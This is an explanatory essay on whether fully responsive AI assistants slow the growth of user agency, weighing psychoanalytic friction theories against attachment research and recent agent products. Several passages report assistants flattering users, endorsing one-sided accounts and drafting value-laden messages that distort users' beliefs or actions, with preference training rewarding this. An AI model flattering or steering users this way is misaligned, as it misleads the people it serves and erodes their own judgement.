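# Whether perfectly responsive AI assistants undermine the growth of user agency

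## What a fully responsive assistant is and what user agency means

An AI assistant is a program that uses a large language model to answer questions, write text and, in newer versions, carry out tasks in the user's own accounts. Developers compete to make assistants responsive. Responsiveness is how promptly, completely and agreeably a helper meets a person's wants, including wants the person has not yet voiced. People disagree about how such help affects the user's agency, the capacity to form one's own goals and judgements and to carry them out. The disagreement matters for AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the right aims, because developers have to decide how much help is good and how soon to give it.

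A man has lent money to an old friend three times and has nearly decided to refuse a fourth loan. On his own, he would put off the message, write it badly, delete it, wonder whether he was being mean, and perhaps ring his friend instead. A fully responsive assistant removes almost all of these steps. He types two lines about the situation and within seconds has a warm, firm message ready to send. The assistant adds that his refusal is reasonable and that his friend has been taking advantage of him, though it has only his account. When a hurt reply arrives at two in the morning, the assistant writes an answer to that too. If it can read his mail, it may have drafted the refusal before he opened the request.

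Parts of this already happen. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to classify and summarise 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. One group of users asked for romantic messages over 50 to 100 or more exchanges. Claude gave them exact wording, emojis and timing ("wait 3-4 hours"), and they appeared to send the text with little or no change before returning for the next message. Some users who had sent AI-drafted messages later expressed regret, with phrases like "it wasn't me". Severe cases of people handing over actions that involve their values were rare, occurring in between one in ten thousand and one in a thousand conversations. But about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of distorting the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions.

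### The five parts of responsiveness

Speed, completeness, agreement, constant availability and anticipation are separate qualities, though they are easy to treat as one because AI assistants tend to combine them. A search engine answers instantly at any hour but leaves the work to the person. A good editor is slow and often disagrees. A long-serving secretary anticipates needs but is available only during working hours.

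Speed removes the wait between wanting something and having it. The man with the insistent friend would have had second thoughts during that wait.

An assistant's help can range in completeness from a hint to a draft to a message already sent. ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026) describes the most complete kind, in which an agent could in theory receive a coworker's email, work out what the user might want to say, and send the reply. The agent is then taking over, which means doing the task for the person instead of helping them do it.

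Agreement includes going along with a request and endorsing the user's version of events. Researchers call agreement sycophancy when it goes beyond what the facts warrant.

*The Intercepted Self* (Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou, 2025), a philosophical paper, cites studies in which users of companion chatbots valued permanent availability and the absence of judgement as advantages over human company. One reason for unease, according to the paper, is that people come to know themselves partly by being seen from someone else's perspective, whereas an assistant responds from within the user's own.

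A user who has to ask for help has at least noticed a want and put it into words, however fast or agreeable the help is. Schiller and colleagues use the term "interception" for when the system begins instead, acting on a forecast of what the user would have started.

### Why training on ratings favours what pleases

Assistants acquire much of this behaviour in training. A developer first trains a language model to predict text from a very large collection, then adjusts it to behave as an assistant. In a common method, people compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developer trains a second model, called a preference model, to predict those choices, then uses reinforcement learning to push the assistant towards answers the preference model scores highly.

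Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe how Meta trained chat characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger with a standard version of this method, the Bradley–Terry model. It turns a difference in scores into a probability that raters prefer answer A to answer B:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, A) − r(x, B)))

Here x is the conversation so far, together with any instructions to the model, and r is the score of an answer in that context. If A scores one point above B, the predicted chance that a rater picks A is about 73%; with a two-point lead, it is about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the raters' choices. The formula includes only what exists when the rater chooses, so it leaves out whether the user regretted the message a week later or could write the next one alone.

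That does not force an assistant to flatter, since a careful rater can prefer a candid answer to a soothing one. The risk is that many raters, and most users, prefer the soothing one. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up at above-baseline rates to conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, values or actions. Even a preference model that developers had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes scored the more disempowering answer higher. The researchers leave open whether short-term ratings are a poor guide to people's interests or people have a robust wish to defer.

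Commercial measures push the same way. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for language models that serve users' well-being, points out that usage-based pricing and retention goals reward fast, low-friction exchanges, while companies rarely measure longer-term outcomes and would struggle to turn them into a training signal. Meta optimised its chat characters for engagement, and in week-long comparisons, seven of the eight models released after the public launch raised engagement over the previous version, by as much as 19.4% on a measure of depth. Over fifteen versions, the share of replies with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60%, and the share with a preachy tone fell from about 25% to under 18%. These characters exist for entertainment and company, so the figures provide little direct evidence about work assistants, and a less preachy tone may well be an improvement.

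Sharma and colleagues note that developers now train assistants on synthetic examples written to match a specification or constitution, as well as on ratings, which makes other training objectives possible, including some that would reward an assistant for holding back.

### Assistants that act before the user asks

Until recently, anticipation was the most speculative of the five parts. OpenAI took an early step towards it in September 2025 with Pulse, a ChatGPT feature that delivers personalised research and updates without a prompt. According to Axios' *With new app, ChatGPT prompts you* (2025), Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, presented it as help "even when you don't think — or know how — to ask". Pulse mostly informed people, while the products of autumn 2026 act for them.

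Meta launched Muse on 8 September 2026. *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes it as a personal agent that "proactively helps people meet their goals". Muse can send email, book travel, fill out forms and negotiate, and it keeps working after the user closes the app. It also makes suggestions unprompted and acts on details the user mentioned only once. In Meta's example, the agent suggests a menu for a dinner party with friends, remembers their dietary restrictions and then sends the invitations. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has written that such an agent will "work 24/7 on your behalf to improve your relationships", among other things.

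OpenAI followed on 29 September with Dots, which *Introducing dots* calls "always-on agents built to handle everything". The Japanese version of the announcement, *dots のご紹介* (2026), says users will feel a dot's real worth when it delivers work that looks as if they had finished it themselves, before they think to ask for it. Dots first required a $100-a-month subscription, but OpenAI extended them to its $20 plan on 2 December (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). OpenAI advertises modest everyday uses. In *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves.

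Muse asks before it sends an email or makes a purchase, and it shows the user a record of what it has done and plans to do. Subscribers in the United States approve a dot's purchases through a ChatGPT wallet, according to *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026). So the man in the example would still approve the refusal himself, but he would not have written it or, perhaps, quite chosen it. Approving something requires less of a person than starting it. Figures on how often users rewrite or reject what an agent proposes would help, but Meta's announcement gives none.

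### What agency consists of

Writing the refusal unaided would have drawn on several capacities at once. The man would have needed self-regulation, the ability to manage his own attention, emotion and effort, to bear his guilt and stay with an unpleasant task. He would have needed persistence to return to the message after two bad drafts, some skill to say no without insult, and enough judgement to ask whether his picture of the friend was fair. He would also have had to decide for himself what his goal was, which might have been to protect the money, keep the friendship or simply stop the requests.

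An assistant can take over the work of one of these capacities without affecting the others. If it corrects only his grammar, he loses a little practice at a skill. Sharma and colleagues argue that losing a skill doesn't necessarily disempower anyone, and compare it to forgetting how to navigate by the stars once one has GPS. In their account, the loss matters when the skill is integral to seeing the world accurately, sensing what one values, or acting on those values. By that test, he can probably leave grammar to the assistant, but not the verdict on his friend. Phrasing is harder to classify, because people often find out what they think of someone by trying to put it into words.

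An assistant that acts on a prediction of someone's goals also helps shape the goals it will predict next, because behaviour shapes preferences as well as expressing them. Schiller and colleagues suggest that the assistant might hold people to their past preferences, making it harder for them to notice that they want something different. It might also learn to exploit how changeable people are to keep them engaged.

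They also ask whether a person can own a plan that an assistant correctly predicted and then carried out, drawing on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's idea that an action is fully a person's own when the person endorses the desire behind it. A person can endorse such a plan afterwards, much as an employer can endorse a letter that a secretary wrote, so the assistant acting first does not by itself stop the plan from being the person's own. This conceptual argument does not establish how often people endorse such plans on reflection and how often they merely let them through.

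Having agency today is different from growing in agency over time. If help lets the man send a good refusal tonight when he would otherwise have given in and lent the money, he has acted on his own decision better than he could have alone. Someone writing in a second language might gain even more. But these gains don't show whether either person will manage without help next year, and help that increases agency now can slow its growth.

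*Who's in Charge?* measures outcomes rather than capacities. A person who lets an AI draft a public comment that misstates their view counts as disempowered on that occasion, even if they could have written an accurate comment themselves. The researchers saw only single conversations, so they could not tell whether anyone's abilities shrank over months. To test whether abilities grow, researchers have to assess the same people again later, usually without the assistant.

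For many skills, performance without the assistant hardly matters if the assistant is always at hand, as the GPS comparison suggests. This is less true of self-regulation, because the man will eventually meet his friend in person and have to keep his temper without the assistant's help.

### How researchers measure an effect

In a randomised experiment, researchers assign people to conditions by chance, such as practising problems with or without an assistant. Random assignment spreads differences in talent and mood across the groups, so if the groups later differ by more than luck would readily produce, the condition is the likely cause. A correlation, written r, measures how closely two quantities move together, on a scale from −1 to +1, where 0 means no linear relation. It does not identify a cause. If heavy users of assistants give up sooner on hard problems, the assistants may have weakened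 their persistence, or people who give up easily may turn to assistants more.

Cohen's d states the size of a difference between two groups. It divides the gap between their averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals spread around the average:

d = (M₁ − M₂) / SD

Suppose people who practised alone work at a hard puzzle for 12 minutes on average, people who practised with an assistant work for 10, and the standard deviation is 4 minutes. Then d, the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation, is 0.5. By convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If the times follow a bell curve, a d of 0.5 means that the average person in the more persistent group outlasts about 69% of the other group. Because d doesn't measure how long an effect lasts, even a large effect can vanish by the following week. Small effects can also add up if they recur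 every day.

### Three views

The friction view, which owes much to the paediatrician and psychoanalyst Donald Winnicott, is that people need some imperfect responses to grow, and so need some friction (effort, delay or disagreement on the way to a result). The responsiveness view is that reliable, prompt help supports independence, and that helpers should not withhold it. The scaffolding view is that the kind and timing of help matter more than the amount, and that the best help lets learners do the task themselves and decreases as they improve.

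## The case that people need imperfect responses to grow

The friction view began as a theory of infancy. Its best-known early statement is Winnicott's (1953) *Transitional Objects and Transitional Phenomena*, which describes a "good enough" mother, not necessarily the baby's own, who at first adapts almost completely to the baby's needs. She offers milk at about the moment the baby wants it, and the baby, who can't yet tell itself from the world, has the illusion of having created the milk by wanting it. She then adapts less and less completely as the baby becomes more able to deal with her failures. A failure here is any incomplete fit between need and response, such as a feed that comes a little late.

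The baby has several ways of coping with such a failure. It learns through repetition that frustration ends, provided the wait is very short at first. It gets a sense that events follow a course. It sucks its thumb, and it remembers, imagines and dreams, which begins to join past, present and future. These are early forms of self-regulation. Winnicott thought that frustration also makes other people real to the baby, because something that always appears exactly when the baby wants it gives no sign of existing independently. "Exact adaptation resembles magic", he wrote, and an object that behaves perfectly is no better than a hallucination. Close adaptation can disturb the baby if it goes on too long.

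Winnicott's evidence was clinical, and included a contrast between two brothers, X and Y. Their mother breast-fed X for seven months, without a bottle or dummy, and he never sucked his thumb. When she weaned him, in her words, "he had nothing to fall back on". Winnicott traced X's later asthma to anxieties that peaked then, and X remained powerfully attached to his mother as an adult. She stopped breast-feeding Y at four months, having learned from her first child to give one bottle a day alongside the breast. Y sucked his thumb, took to the end of a blanket that he called his "Baa", and grew up without trouble. The contrast fits the theory, since Y had substitutes for his mother from early on. But she had also been lonely and anxious when X was born, she had more experience by the time she had Y, and brothers differ anyway. The pair can therefore only illustrate the theory, which is how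 Winnicott used them.

### Help that arrives before the signal

In a 1960 paper reprinted in *The maturational processes and the facilitating environment* (1965), Winnicott argues that the way a mother responds to her baby should change as the baby develops. While the baby still feels merged with her, the more exactly she understands its needs, the better. Once it feels separate, it becomes able to give a signal, and she should let the signal guide her.

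According to Winnicott, even a very good mother can go wrong by always doing the right thing at the right moment, before the baby has asked. Some mothers become this practised after having several children. "The creative gesture, the cry, the protest" then never appear, and the baby has no way to control the good things that happen to it. In his view, it can only stay merged with its mother or reject her altogether.

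Winnicott saw the same thing in the treatment of adults. Patients often fail to give the clues an analyst needs, so the analyst can do nothing, and he thought this limit on the analyst's power was important to the patient. After a few years, analysts tire of going at the patient's pace and start to interpret from what they have learned over time. Their interpretation may well be correct, but the patient has to reject it "because it is not his". Student analysts sometimes do better work because they know less.

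This is an argument for non-anticipation, which means waiting for a person to express a need before meeting it, and it is separate from the argument for gradual failure. A helper who waits for a request and then meets it instantly and in full, as an ordinary chatbot does, avoids anticipation but leaves the person no frustration to cope with. Agents such as Muse and Dots, which can start without a prompt, are closer to the over-practised mother, although an adult, unlike a baby, can reject unrequested help, for example by deleting a draft left in the outbox.

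### Kohut's optimal frustration

The psychoanalyst Heinz Kohut came to a similar idea through adult patients whose self-esteem collapsed after small slights and disappointments. Kohut and Wolf explain in *The Disorders of the Self and their Treatment* (1978) that a small child relies on other people for psychological work it can't yet do. The child gains confidence when adults take pleasure in it, and their calm helps it settle. It experiences these people as part of itself and expects to control them much as adults expect to control their own arms and legs.

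When the adults a child depends on fail in minor, non-traumatic ways, the child gradually develops, in response, a self that takes over what those adults had been doing. The child does more than copy them. Kohut and Wolf compare the process to digestion, in which the body breaks down foreign protein and builds its own from the parts. The process can't start unless the adults have first responded well enough to the child's needs.

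Kohut and Wolf give the example of a parent who shares a child's delight in showing off and then, perhaps a minute later, reins in the display because the child has become anxious and overexcited. They call such moments "optimal frustrations" and say that they work together with "optimal gratifications". They present the theory as a progress report. It draws on what adult patients relived during analysis, from which the analysts inferred what the parents had been like. It is hard to tell from such evidence whether a parent failed too often or the child was unusually easy to hurt.

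### The argument in steps

Neither Winnicott nor Kohut had assistants in mind. To reach a conclusion about them, the reasoning needs six premises.

1. People who can't yet cope alone need help that fits their needs closely. (Clinical observation.)
2. As they become able to cope, a small gap between what they want and what they get prompts them to use capacities of their own, such as waiting, asking or calming themselves. (Clinical observation.)
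3. Those capacities grow through such use, and grow less without it. (Empirical.)
4. A helper who closes every gap, or acts before the person asks, takes away occasions for using them. (True almost by definition.)
5. People do not get enough of these occasions elsewhere. (Empirical.)
6. AI assistants help in this way, and many of their users could cope with less help. (Empirical.)

Therefore AI assistants slow the growth of their users' agency.

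The two premises that rest on clinical observation are also claims about the world that researchers could test. Their label describes the support that the two analysts gave for them. If all six premises hold, the conclusion follows. The argument depends most on the third and fifth.

On the third, the primary texts make claims of different strengths. Winnicott wrote that an infant "can" gain from frustration if all goes well, and "can" be disturbed by adaptation that stays too close. Frustration may therefore be one route to growth among several, along with play, imitation and success with someone's help. Kohut and Wolf make the stronger claim that the self forms as a consequence of small failures. The argument against assistants depends on something close to this stronger claim, because if other routes work as well, a person could grow without the frustration.

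The fifth premise is easy to overlook because it hardly matters for a baby, whose main carer is most of its world. An adult with an assistant still deals with many people and things that don't adapt at all. The man who refuses his friend a loan still gets a hurt reply, however smoothly the assistant phrased the refusal. The argument is strongest where an assistant displaces other people or takes over nearly everything a person finds hard.

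The argument also has to extend from infants to adults. Winnicott gave some support for this, since he believed that nobody ever finishes the task of accepting reality, and that parents and educators still have to disillusion children after weaning. But adults who open a chatbot already know that the world doesn't obey their wishes. The question for them is whether particular capacities keep growing or fade, and answering it requires evidence about adults.

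Neither Winnicott nor Kohut and Wolf recommended failing people on purpose. In Winnicott's account, mothers make the change without being taught to and without knowing the theory. Kohut and Wolf thought that what parents are shapes a child's self more than what they do. Even if every premise is true, the argument shows only that perfect help has a drawback. That doesn't settle whether a helper should add obstacles, because a deliberate obstacle may not affect a person the way an ordinary human shortcoming does.

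### The view applied to AI

In *The Code That Binds Us*, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) count limits on personal development among the risks of relationships with AI assistants. They cite a user of Replika, a companion chatbot, who was glad not to have to deal with a partner's family, children or friends and said, "I'm in control, and I can do what I want". One of their concerns is that people whose companions always agree with them have little reason to ask where they might be wrong. An assistant may even be unable to disagree, because of how it works or how its developers designed it, but its human manner may lead users to take its agreement for a considered opinion.

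Another concern is what users come to expect of other people. Someone used to only as much friction as is comfortable may lose patience with friends or withdraw from them. Manzini and colleagues contrast this comfortable friction with the genuine friction of running into another person's will. The mother Winnicott describes also adjusts her failures, but to what the baby can bear, which may be much more than it would choose. If users could set how often an assistant may contradict them, they would get only the comfortable kind of friction.

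Manzini and colleagues fear that developers who attend only to users' immediate preferences will never build an assistant that supports growth for the people who want it. The paper does not claim that everyone ought to use an assistant for self-improvement, a demand that would be hard to defend even between friends.

Anat Perry, a social psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, wrote *In defense of social friction* (2026), a commentary in *Science* on experiments by Myra Cheng and colleagues. In those experiments, flattering chatbots made people less willing to apologise. Friction with other people feels bad, Perry said in Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, "but we learn from it". She was talking about feedback, such as a friend's objection, which shows people how their conduct looks from outside. The less of it they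 get, the less they know about how to deal with others.

The remedy depends on whether people need friction for the feedback or for the frustration. If they need the feedback, an assistant could kindly tell the man, within an otherwise complete and immediate answer, that his friend may have reasons he hasn't mentioned. He would get some of the information without the wait or the distress, but he could learn how this particular friend reacts only from the friend.

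*Against Frictionless AI*, by the psychologists Zohar, Bloom and Inzlicht (2026), makes the broadest version of this case, extending it from relationships to work. The paper argues that using AI puts outcome before process and so removes "desirable difficulties", obstacles that slow practice down but improve learning. It claims that people stand to lose the struggles that teach them, the labour that makes life meaningful and "the loneliness that connects us".

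Paul Bloom had already made the case about loneliness in a *New Yorker* essay. According to Pereira's (2025) summary in *In the News*, Bloom argued that AI companions that relieve loneliness might undermine essential parts of what makes people human. He called loneliness "a little like a toothache of the soul". A toothache is miserable, but it gets people to the dentist. Similarly, if an AI companion dulls a person's loneliness, they have less reason to look for company.

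That reasoning assumes the person can find company. In Nautilus' *What's Wrong with Having an AI Friend?* (2025), Bloom described an 80-year-old with dementia who gets no visitors, and said a chatbot would talk with them for hours despite the repetition. "What could be better?" he asked. In the same interview, he worried about young people, who he thinks don't improve without pushback. The two judgements are consistent if discomfort is worth keeping only when a person can do something about it.

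### Skill, feeling and meaning

Writers who defend friction often treat three claims as one: that it teaches skill, that it teaches people to regulate their feelings, and that it gives achievement its meaning. Any one of these could be true without the others, and evidence for one does little to support the rest.

The claim about skill is that people learn through effort, so a person who skips the effort learns less. A man who writes ten awkward refusals will probably get better at refusing. But how much he loses by getting help depends on which effort it spares him. Searching for a tone that is firm without being cruel may teach him something, while struggling to type on a cracked phone won't. A good example from an assistant might also teach him more than his own tenth bad draft. A fair test therefore has to compare working unaided with both the best help available and having the whole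 task done for him.

Learning to regulate feelings is different, because people learn from the unpleasantness itself. *Social friction vs. cognitive efficiency*, a 2026 comparison of how people seek help from human communities and from AI, borrows a mechanism from cognitive behavioural therapy. A learner who dreads an instructor's criticism asks an AI instead and feels immediate relief, which makes the same choice more likely next time. But the learner never discovers that criticism is bearable, so the fear stays. Therapists call this kind of avoidance a safety behaviour. The learner might get excellent answers and fall behind only in the ability to face an instructor.

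Working through a hard sum can teach arithmetic, but it would not help with that fear. The mechanism also applies only to people who are avoiding something. A student who asks an AI because it is quicker, and who would happily ask the teacher, has no fear for the AI to preserve. How far the argument extends beyond anxious users depends on why people use assistants.

The claim about meaning concerns what effort adds to achievements and relationships, rather than growth. *The Machine Speaks*, a 2024 paper on conversational AI and effort, suggests that achievement is in some senses impossible without effort, and that effort in a relationship can create care as well as reveal it. Its example is a husband who looks after his wife through a long illness. His devotion shows how much he loves her and may also deepen that love. By the same reasoning, a gifted writer who lets an assistant compose a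 letter to his wife loses no skill, but the letter may mean less to both of them.

Researchers can test whether people feel this way about effort, but no experiment can determine whether they are right to value it. The claim about meaning also doesn't imply that every task should take effort. The paper concedes that effort is a burden people always wish to be rid of, and few people would want to work harder on a tax return to make it more meaningful. Someone could fully accept the claim and still think that assistants leave agency intact, so the case that assistants weaken agency has to rest mainly on skill and emotional regulation.

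### Failure beyond a person's capacity

The founders of the friction view set a limit on it. Winnicott wrote that a baby can't begin to form a relationship to external reality unless its caregiver adapts to its needs almost exactly at the start. When care fails too early or too badly, the baby has to react when it should just be able to exist. Winnicott called such interruptions "annihilation" and thought that each one weakens the developing self. For Kohut and Wolf, failures help a child grow only if they are minor and come after a period in which adults have met the child's needs. So the theory predicts harm at both extremes of responsiveness and the best growth somewhere between them. Edward Tronick and other psychologists later looked for this pattern by filming infants with their caregivers.

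The same limit makes the theory hard to test. If a person grows after a setback, a supporter can say the setback was within their capacity, and if they suffer, that it was beyond it. To avoid this circular reasoning, researchers have to measure what someone can bear before the setback happens. Winnicott offered no such measure. He relied on the mother, whose care he described as reliable but not mechanically so. She knows what her baby can stand because she identifies with it, but even she has to keep adjusting, since a small child may need her to understand without a signal one minute and to wait for one the next.

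A rule that made an assistant wait ten minutes before drafting any difficult message would be mechanical in this sense. It might give the man with the insistent friend useful time to reconsider, but it would also delay help for someone in a panic. The assistant may not be able to tell from a two-line message which of them is asking.

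## The case that reliable, responsive help supports independence

Attachment theory gives a reason to answer someone in a panic at once. John Bowlby, a British psychiatrist, developed the theory from the 1950s onwards to explain why young children seek out particular adults and are so distressed by separation. In *The Role of Attachment in Personality Development and Psychopathology*, he describes a control system a little like the one that keeps body temperature steady. Fright, tiredness or illness switches it on and sends the child to its caregiver, until comfort switches it off and the child goes back to playing and exploring. Bowlby calls a caregiver the child can count on in this way a secure base.

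On Bowlby's account, a child ventures out because it knows its parent will be "responsive when called upon". A child who isn't sure has to keep checking, so unreliable help makes the child cling. A secure child's excursions grow from half days at about two and a half to weeks or months in adolescence. Bowlby thought people of any age explore more when they feel secure.

He disliked the word "dependency", partly because it makes a normal need sound like a weakness. He also denied that clinging children are usually overindulged. Some children were so close to their mothers that they struggled to make a life outside the family. He traced most of these cases to mothers who had grown up insecure themselves and now looked to their children for care.

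In Bowlby's theory, children don't need Winnicott's small failures, because a child who feels safe enough to explore meets difficulties anyway, such as falling over or having a spade taken by another child. This is the best argument for responsive assistants. The man with the insistent friend may be more willing to call the friend and have the argument if he knows he can get advice afterwards at any hour. But he may also use the assistant to avoid the call. A parent who comforts a child doesn't then explore on the child's behalf, whereas an assistant can often do the user's activity for them. So attachment theory supports help that returns people to their own activity much more than help that replaces it.

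### What Ainsworth meant by sensitivity

Mary Ainsworth, a psychologist and colleague of Bowlby's, wrote rating scales for long observations of mothers and babies at home in Baltimore. Her *Maternal Sensitivity Scales* defines sensitivity as noticing the baby's signals, interpreting them accurately, and responding appropriately and promptly. She included promptness because a baby can connect a response with its own signal only if the response comes soon enough, and she assumed that babies gain a "sense of competence" from finding that their signals work.

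Sensitivity, as Ainsworth used the term, doesn't require a mother to comply with every wish. Ainsworth thought that from about the second year, the best response is often a compromise between what the child wants and what will make it feel secure and competent in the long run. A mother can slightly frustrate a demand and warmly encourage a request, so that the child learns she is a partner and not "an instrument of his will". Even a mother who scores 7 out of 9 for sensitivity sometimes responds in a way that doesn't fit the baby's state or need.

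A separate scale measures how often a mother interrupts what the baby is doing. A mother can be interfering without ever using force if she is "at" the baby most of the time, instructing and directing it. A cooperative mother waits for a natural break, builds games on something the baby has started, and puts breakable things out of reach so that she seldom has to step in. Ainsworth warned that some babies become passive after months of interference. They stop reaching for the bottle, so their mothers no longer need to hold their hands down and may look less interfering than they were.

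By these standards, an agent that makes unprompted suggestions could be highly sensitive and still interfere. Its user may rarely override it because it predicts well or because they have stopped trying. The responsiveness view is therefore strongest as a defence of quick, reliable and accurate help. Ainsworth's scales don't support flattery, and they support acting early only when the person has given at least a slight sign of wanting it.

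Ainsworth (1979) reported that mothers of securely attached one-year-olds had responded more sensitively throughout the first year than mothers of anxiously attached ones. Later meta-analyses found a weaker link.

### Whether prompt answers reduce crying

*Infant Crying and Maternal Responsiveness* (Bell and Ainsworth, 1972) reported that mothers who left their babies crying for longer in one quarter of the first year tended to have babies who cried for longer in the next. Many parents once feared the opposite, that answering every cry would spoil a baby by rewarding it for crying. Observers visited 26 mothers and babies for about four hours every three weeks during that year and noted each cry and how the mother responded. According to *Response to commentary by Davis and Kramer* (Bilgin, 2021), the most responsive of these mothers ignored 13% of cries by the last quarter and the least responsive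 ignored 63%.

The finding soon reached parents. Hubbard and van IJzendoorn report in *Responsiveness to infant crying* that a Dutch parenting magazine adopted it in 1973 and kept relying on it, and that childcare writers turned it into the rule that you can't spoil a baby by responding promptly.

In 1977 the psychologists Gewirtz and Boyd objected to the statistics. A baby who cries a lot gives its mother more crying to ignore, and may well go on crying a lot in the following months whatever she does. Ainsworth and Bell replied that 26 mother-baby pairs were too few for the analysis their critics wanted. They accepted that their conclusion was unproven and called for a replication.

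Hubbard and van IJzendoorn, in *Does Maternal Responsiveness Increase Infant Crying?*, provided one. Observers visited 50 Dutch families twelve times over nine months, with a wireless microphone near the baby to time the crying. The original pattern reappeared. A mother's unresponsiveness in the first quarter (U₁) correlated at 0.53 with her baby's crying in the second (C₂). But U₁ also correlated at 0.81 with crying in the first quarter (C₁), which in turn correlated at 0.64 with C₂. A partial correlation estimates what remains of the link between U₁ and C₂ among babies who cried equally at the start:

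r(U₁, C₂ given C₁) = [0.53 − (0.81 × 0.64)] / √[(1 − 0.81²)(1 − 0.64²)] ≈ 0.03

Almost none of the correlation between unanswered crying and later crying remains after accounting for how much the babies cried early on. Babies who cried a lot early on also cried more later, and their mothers left more crying unanswered, which is enough to produce the correlation.

Further analyses of the same families found the opposite pattern. *Are infant crying and maternal responsiveness during the first year related* (2000) reports that the more often mothers ignored crying in the first nine weeks, the less often their babies cried in the next nine. The paper suggests that "benign neglect" of fussing may help babies learn to cope with mild distress, a view close to Winnicott's. This reversal is weaker evidence than the disappearance of the original link, because crying and unresponsiveness are so closely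 correlated that small errors can greatly change the estimates. Less crying also doesn't prove greater independence, since a baby may stop crying because nobody comes. In this sample, crying at home was unrelated to whether babies were securely attached.

In the paper, the mothers who responded most promptly were those of avoidant babies, who tend to turn away from their mothers after a short separation. Of the paper's results, this one fits the responsiveness view least well. Evidently, speed alone doesn't make a secure base. Hubbard and van IJzendoorn proposed that caregivers should answer severe distress promptly but need not answer every fuss, and they wanted researchers to test the idea before anyone made it a rule. If the idea is right, an assistant would have good reason to reply at once to someone in a panic and less reason to hurry for someone mildly annoyed by an email.

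### The dependency paradox in adults

Brooke Feeney, a psychologist who studies couples, applied the idea of a secure base to adult relationships. She predicted that people whose partners accept their dependence when they need help will become more self-sufficient as a result. *The dependency paradox in close relationships* (2007) tests this prediction in two studies. Couples reported how far they accepted each other's needs and how independently they functioned, and researchers observed them together in a laboratory. In one procedure, a person worked on a task alone while the researchers varied the help that seemed to come from the partner. The researchers also followed couples for six months to see whether earlier acceptance predicted how independently people pursued their goals. The results all supported the prediction.

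Some of this evidence has a weakness like the one Gewirtz and Boyd found in the crying study. People can easily accept the dependence of a partner who rarely relies on them, so self-sufficiency may produce acceptance as well as result from it. Measuring acceptance six months before the outcome helps, but a confident person might have had an accepting partner and firm goals all along. Varying the assistance gives better evidence of cause, because the researchers, rather than the couples, decided what help people received. But it shows how people respond during a single task, and an assistant's effect on a user's abilities might take months to appear.

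The hypothesis also concerns help "when needed", so a partner who took over tasks that the other person was managing well would not be accepting dependence in Feeney's sense. *Social support is a balancing act* (Jakubiak, Fuentes and colleagues, 2022), a later paper that Feeney co-wrote, treats support for independence and support for dependence as things a partner has to combine.

Support from a partner can also backfire. In *Dependent, but not Perfectionistic, Dysfunctional Attitudes Predict Worsened Mood and Appraisals*, Felix and Hooker (2016) had 29 couples record their moods and the emotional support they received each day. People with more dependent attitudes tended to feel worse, and to judge themselves or the relationship more harshly, after receiving support. This may be partly because partners offer more support on bad days. But if the support is the cause, the people who rely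 on others most may benefit least from it, which the dependency paradox would not predict. Some of the effect presumably comes from being in someone's debt or looking incapable in front of them, and an AI assistant might spare people both.

### What adults may choose to give up

Adults can't keep up every skill, and unlike small children, whose parents choose for them, they usually decide for themselves which ones to practise. Someone who hands complaint letters to an assistant and spends the time learning the cello has exercised agency by choosing what to be good at, even if they would now write worse letters themselves. Anyone who thinks the assistant should have added friction has to show that the person lost something that matters to their own aims, or that other people are entitled to rely on the skill, as patients are with a surgeon's.

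Much friction teaches nothing. An hour on hold with an insurance company builds little skill, and some people can't easily spare the time and effort. A woman with chronic fatigue may have two good hours a day, and if she spends one disputing a bill, she has one left for everything she cares about. A man who can't use his hands exercises agency when he tells a carer what to cook, and an assistant that writes and sends his letters as he directs extends that control. Someone who works full-time and looks after a parent with dementia already faces plenty of obstacles. The friction argument depends on the premise that people don't get enough practice at coping elsewhere, which is false for many disabled or overburdened people.

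Defenders of friction can reply that people rarely make this choice deliberately. They hand over one email at a time and never decide to become less patient. They may not even notice how they use an assistant. *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions* (2026) cites a study in which conversation logs showed 92.9% of students behaving towards a chatbot in companionship-style ways, while only 11.8% said they used AI for companionship. Part of the gap may depend on how companionship is defined, since a student can chat warmly with a chatbot while using it for coursework. Still, the gap is too wide to safely assume that users know what they have chosen.

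This reply gives good reason to tell people what they may lose and to make it easy for them to change their minds. It doesn't establish that someone else should choose for them, and whether developers may do so through training is a separate question about paternalism. *The Machine Speaks*, Hartford and Stein's defence of effort, leaves the decision with users and asks them to think carefully, even if only for themselves, about which of these technologies to use and in which parts of their lives.

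### Empathy on demand

The case for responsiveness also applies to comfort. Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues argue in *In praise of empathic AI* that AI can simulate empathy without human biases and, despite serious pitfalls, could improve human welfare. They focus on how an AI system's expressions of empathy make people feel and set aside whether the system feels anything. Recent studies reviewed in *AI-Generated Empathy* give their argument some support. People rate AI-written language as more empathic than human-written language, though they rate a text lower when they believe an AI wrote it.

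Michael Inzlicht and Paul Bloom, two of the four people who made that case, also co-wrote *Against Frictionless AI* with Zohar. The positions are compatible in the same way as Bloom's two judgements about loneliness. Comfort from a machine may help people who have no other source of it without being good for those who do. Hartford and Stein similarly concede that it would be remiss to dismiss therapeutic chatbots hastily when mental health care is so scarce and expensive.

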